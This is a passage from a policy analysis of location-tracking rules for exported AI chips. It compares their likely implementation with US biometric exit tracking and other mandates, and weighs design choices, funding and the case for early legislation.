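| Setting up chip pings | Congress, BIS, four designers and a server operator | 7 | 93% | 70% |
| Setting up pings and following up an alert | The same seven, an exporter, a reseller, a data-centre owner and the host government | 11 | 90% | 57% |

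Judged by the number of organisations involved, chip tracking looks far easier than air exit, which is consistent with the third position. But having few participants helps little if one of them is unwilling or has an unusually hard job. Land exit requires the fewest organisations and is the least finished, even though CBP runs the land ports itself and does not depend on airlines there. A records exchange with Mexico like the one with Canada would need only the US and Mexican governments to agree, and it still does not exist. Compute reporting also involved few parties, BIS and at most 15 companies, and one president ended it.

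The formula also assumes that parties decide independently, but airlines did not. None joined the 2009 trials, and many later accepted cameras because the cameras saved them work. If a single cause made all 118 parties in the first row agree or refuse together, and each had a 95 percent chance of agreeing, the chance of success would be 95 percent, not 0.2 percent.

The formula also assumes that each party is asked only once. Suppose each of 70 parties has a 95 percent chance of agreeing, and any that refuses gets a second, independent 95 percent chance. The probability that all 70 eventually agree rises from 2.8 to 84 percent. Asking again takes time, which may explain why many mandates are met late instead of failing.

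*Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) found no empirical basis for the probabilities Pressman and Wildavsky used and concluded that their model fits only one special case of how programmes proceed. Air exit is not that case, because it did not need every airport to be useful. In 2023 CBP had cameras at 44 airports, about 38 percent of the number in the table, but photographed some 80 percent of the travellers it covered. The percentages in the table are therefore not forecasts. They mainly show that the argument that chips would be easier depends on what happens after an alert as well as on who installs the software.

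### Where chips are harder

Partial coverage is less useful against chip smugglers than for tracking departing visitors. Most visitors have nothing to hide, and the Brazilian engineer would gladly have scanned her passport at Laredo if someone had asked. Smugglers buy chips to break export rules, so if 80 percent of exported chips answered location pings, the diverted ones would mostly be among the other 20 percent. Some smugglers would also try to fake a diverted chip's location.

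*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that regulators should accept equipment that shows when somebody has tampered with it, rather than wait for hardware that nobody can break into. International nuclear inspectors take a similar approach. This is more achievable, but it again requires someone to inspect the equipment in person.

The sites to be inspected are also in other countries. CBP could put a camera on its own side of the Progreso bridge, but a foreign government could keep American inspectors out of a data centre or forbid the software. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier 2025) quotes a news report that alleged location tracking was one of the concerns when China's cyber regulator questioned Nvidia in 2025. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow 2026) reports that Beijing also objected when senators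 moved to put the three chip measures in the defence bill. But the system depends less on China than on Malaysia, Singapore and other countries through which chips pass.

The United States has more influence over chip buyers than it had over foreign ports, because Nvidia can refuse one data centre its next shipment and sell the chips to somebody else. The threat of losing supply works on companies that expect to buy again, but it does little against a shell company that plans to disappear after one order.

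Delay would also do more damage to AI verification than to biometric exit. A complete record of departures would be about as useful in 2026 as it would have been in 1998. Export controls are meant to preserve a technological lead, which can vanish while officials write the rules. If the compute used to train leading models keeps doubling every six months, it will grow sixteenfold in two years and about a millionfold in ten. The growth may well slow, but a system designed for today's chips and finished in 2036 could be checking equipment that hardly matters.

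*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* identifies another time limit. Controls built into chips are practical partly because so few companies can make advanced chips, and that may not last. The hardest mechanisms could take up to eight years to develop and spread, about as long as the opportunity to use them. This is a good reason to start research early, and a reason not to make an export law depend on new hardware when timing checks can run on many existing chips.

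### Testing the design choices

Congress and Commerce can still choose how a chip law would work. The table gives the strongest supporting case for each common suggestion and a case that counts against it.

| Design choice | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Staged duties | Railroads had to install hardware before they could get extra time | The 2000 act set three staged dates for exit records, and no complete system followed |
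| A trial period | CBP's facial recognition trials grew into the present airport system | The exit trials of 2004 to 2009 led to no permanent system |
| One body responsible for checking | CBP runs a single matching service for many airlines | Drug tracing largely works with records spread across thousands of companies |
| Dedicated funding | Passenger railroads, which had less money than freight lines, finished with the help of grants | Oakland had its money and still built almost nothing for years |
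| A named owner in government | Cameras spread after CBP took over exit in 2013 | The INS was clearly in charge from 1996 and did not finish |
| Penalties | Railroads faced daily fines and eventually complied | The ban on unscanned containers was too costly to enforce |
| Public performance measures | Figures for 2018 showed how far passenger railroads were behind | Europe publishes registrations and refusals, which do not show how many departures the system missed |
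| A fallback without new hardware | Canada's entry records closed the gap at the northern border | Passenger lists made biometric air exit seem less urgent |

None of these choices guarantees success, partly because most cases combined several of them. But some of the pairs suggest when a choice is likely to work. Staged deadlines had more effect when a railroad that missed one lost its claim to more time. CBP could expand its camera trials itself, while the earlier US-VISIT office tested equipment at ports it did not run.

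CSET's testing period would therefore need an end date, a standard for success and a rule for what happens next. One option is to make pings compulsory wherever they have passed the test, unless BIS publishes a reason to use something else. Inaction would then lead to a stricter system, rather than a later deadline as it did under the container law.

A second CSET recommendation covers chips that change hands. A single entity, which could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, would keep a register of where each chip is supposed to be and report when it is somewhere else. After a resale, it would update the register and continue the checks. Otherwise, the seller could say the chips were no longer its responsibility, and the buyer might never have accepted the duty.

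CSET would also have a BIS-certified third party run the landmark and reporting servers, because chip designers have a conflict of interest: a designer that finds diverted chips has found a problem with one of its own customers. This is probably the right permanent arrangement, but it could delay the start. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS has no system for accrediting outside auditors of chip exports, so it would have to create one first. Chip designers could run the first checks under BIS's supervision and hand them over by a fixed date. Without that date, Nvidia might remain in charge simply because its system was already running.

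BIS should be able to fund the landmark servers. The administration has requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027, and the highest estimate for the servers, $12.5 million a year, is less than 3 percent of that. Staff to follow up alerts would cost more, and Avellar and Grunewald think BIS would be short of resources even with the requested budget. They favour methods that companies or accredited auditors can carry out.

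A fee on exported chips could pay for the follow-up work. If exporters shipped a million covered chips a year, a $50 fee on each would raise $50 million and add about 0.1 percent to the price of a $37,500 chip. Unlike the visa fees that pay for biometric exit, this revenue would rise with the number of chips to track. It would still fall if sales collapsed, even though older chips would need checking.

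A useful fallback would make diversion harder even if pings never worked well. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* notes that smugglers can set up a shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars. It proposed lowering the limit in a licence exception for small orders, from the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year to 200, for each firm in a country with a high risk of diversion. Diverting 8,000 chips would then take 40 shell companies instead of five. The companies would still be cheap, but investigators would have more directors, addresses and bank accounts to find. BIS's new licence rules of November 2026 may have made the exact numbers out of date, but the idea would still apply to any exception that lets small buyers avoid scrutiny.

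The fallback could also make everyone less willing to finish the better system, as passenger lists did for biometric exit. Public data on what the fallback misses would help. BIS could publish the share of exported chips that had responded in the past month, the share of alerts that had innocent explanations, and the time from an alert to a site visit. A count of completed inventories would be less useful, because a company that had diverted its chips could still complete one.

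Such measures make sense only if officials know what the law is for. *Top-down and Bottom-up Approaches to Implementation* (Sabatier, 1986) lists clear and consistent objectives among six conditions for implementing a law effectively. Such objectives give officials legal support and everyone else a standard for judging the results. In 1998 Congress wanted a record of every departure by land and no significant disruption to traffic, but didn't specify which mattered more. The June 2026 draft leaves a similar conflict unresolved between detecting smuggling and limiting costs. Congress could reduce it by setting a minimum detection rate that Commerce could not lower to limit costs.

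Another of Sabatier's conditions is an adequate causal theory, a sound account of how the required action would produce the intended result. The theory behind biometric exit was weak because ICE could pursue only a fraction of the overstays the system found. The theory is more plausible for chips, as long as BIS uses alerts to stop later shipments.

### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

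Whether to act now or wait depends heavily on what officials would do later. Suppose smugglers continue to divert 225,000 chips a year, the average implied by the estimate for 2024 and 2025. Congress could pass an early rule that begins in 2028 and stops 20 percent of that trade, or wait for proof and pass a stronger rule that begins in 2030 and stops 60 percent. Both percentages are invented for illustration.

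| Policy | Chips kept from smugglers, 2028 to 2031 |
|---|---|
| Weak rule from 2028, never tightened | 180,000 |
| Strong rule from 2030, after a trial | 270,000 |
| Weak rule from 2028, tightened to 60 percent in 2030 | 360,000 |

If the later law were certain to pass, acting early would be better on average only if Commerce had more than a 50 percent chance of tightening its rule. But if the later law had less than a two-thirds chance of passing, acting early would be better even if Commerce never tightened its rule. The calculation leaves out the burden on honest customers and the possibility that smugglers would learn from a weak system how to beat a strong one, both of which would favour waiting.

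Commerce's first proposed rule would help show whether it intended to tighten later. If the rule required reports of failed checks and set a date for comparing methods, it would strengthen the case for early legislation. If it accepted self-scheduled inventories and set no date for a review, those who wanted proof first would have the better case. The exit programme gives mixed evidence about whether Congress would return to the subject. Congress passed at least ten more acts on exit by 2015, but some postponed or narrowed the original order.

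The two sides also disagree about whether companies would test the technology without a law. Nvidia could partly settle this by publishing its failure rates and refusing to supply a customer whose chips had gone missing. It has declined to say whether its software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America. Nvidia announced its requirement for neoclouds while the bill was before Congress, so that decision does not show what it would do without such pressure. If the defence bill passed without the tracking provision and Nvidia still enforced the requirement a year later, the case for waiting would be stronger.

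The claim that a few chip designers can succeed where airports struggled needs evidence from outside the United States. BIS and the companies could stage alerts at data centres in several countries, without warning the local operators, and measure how long inspectors took to reach the racks. If most visits happened within a week or two, the small number of companies would be a real advantage. If owners or host governments often refused entry, container scanning would be a better comparison than biometric exit, and better pings would not solve the problem.
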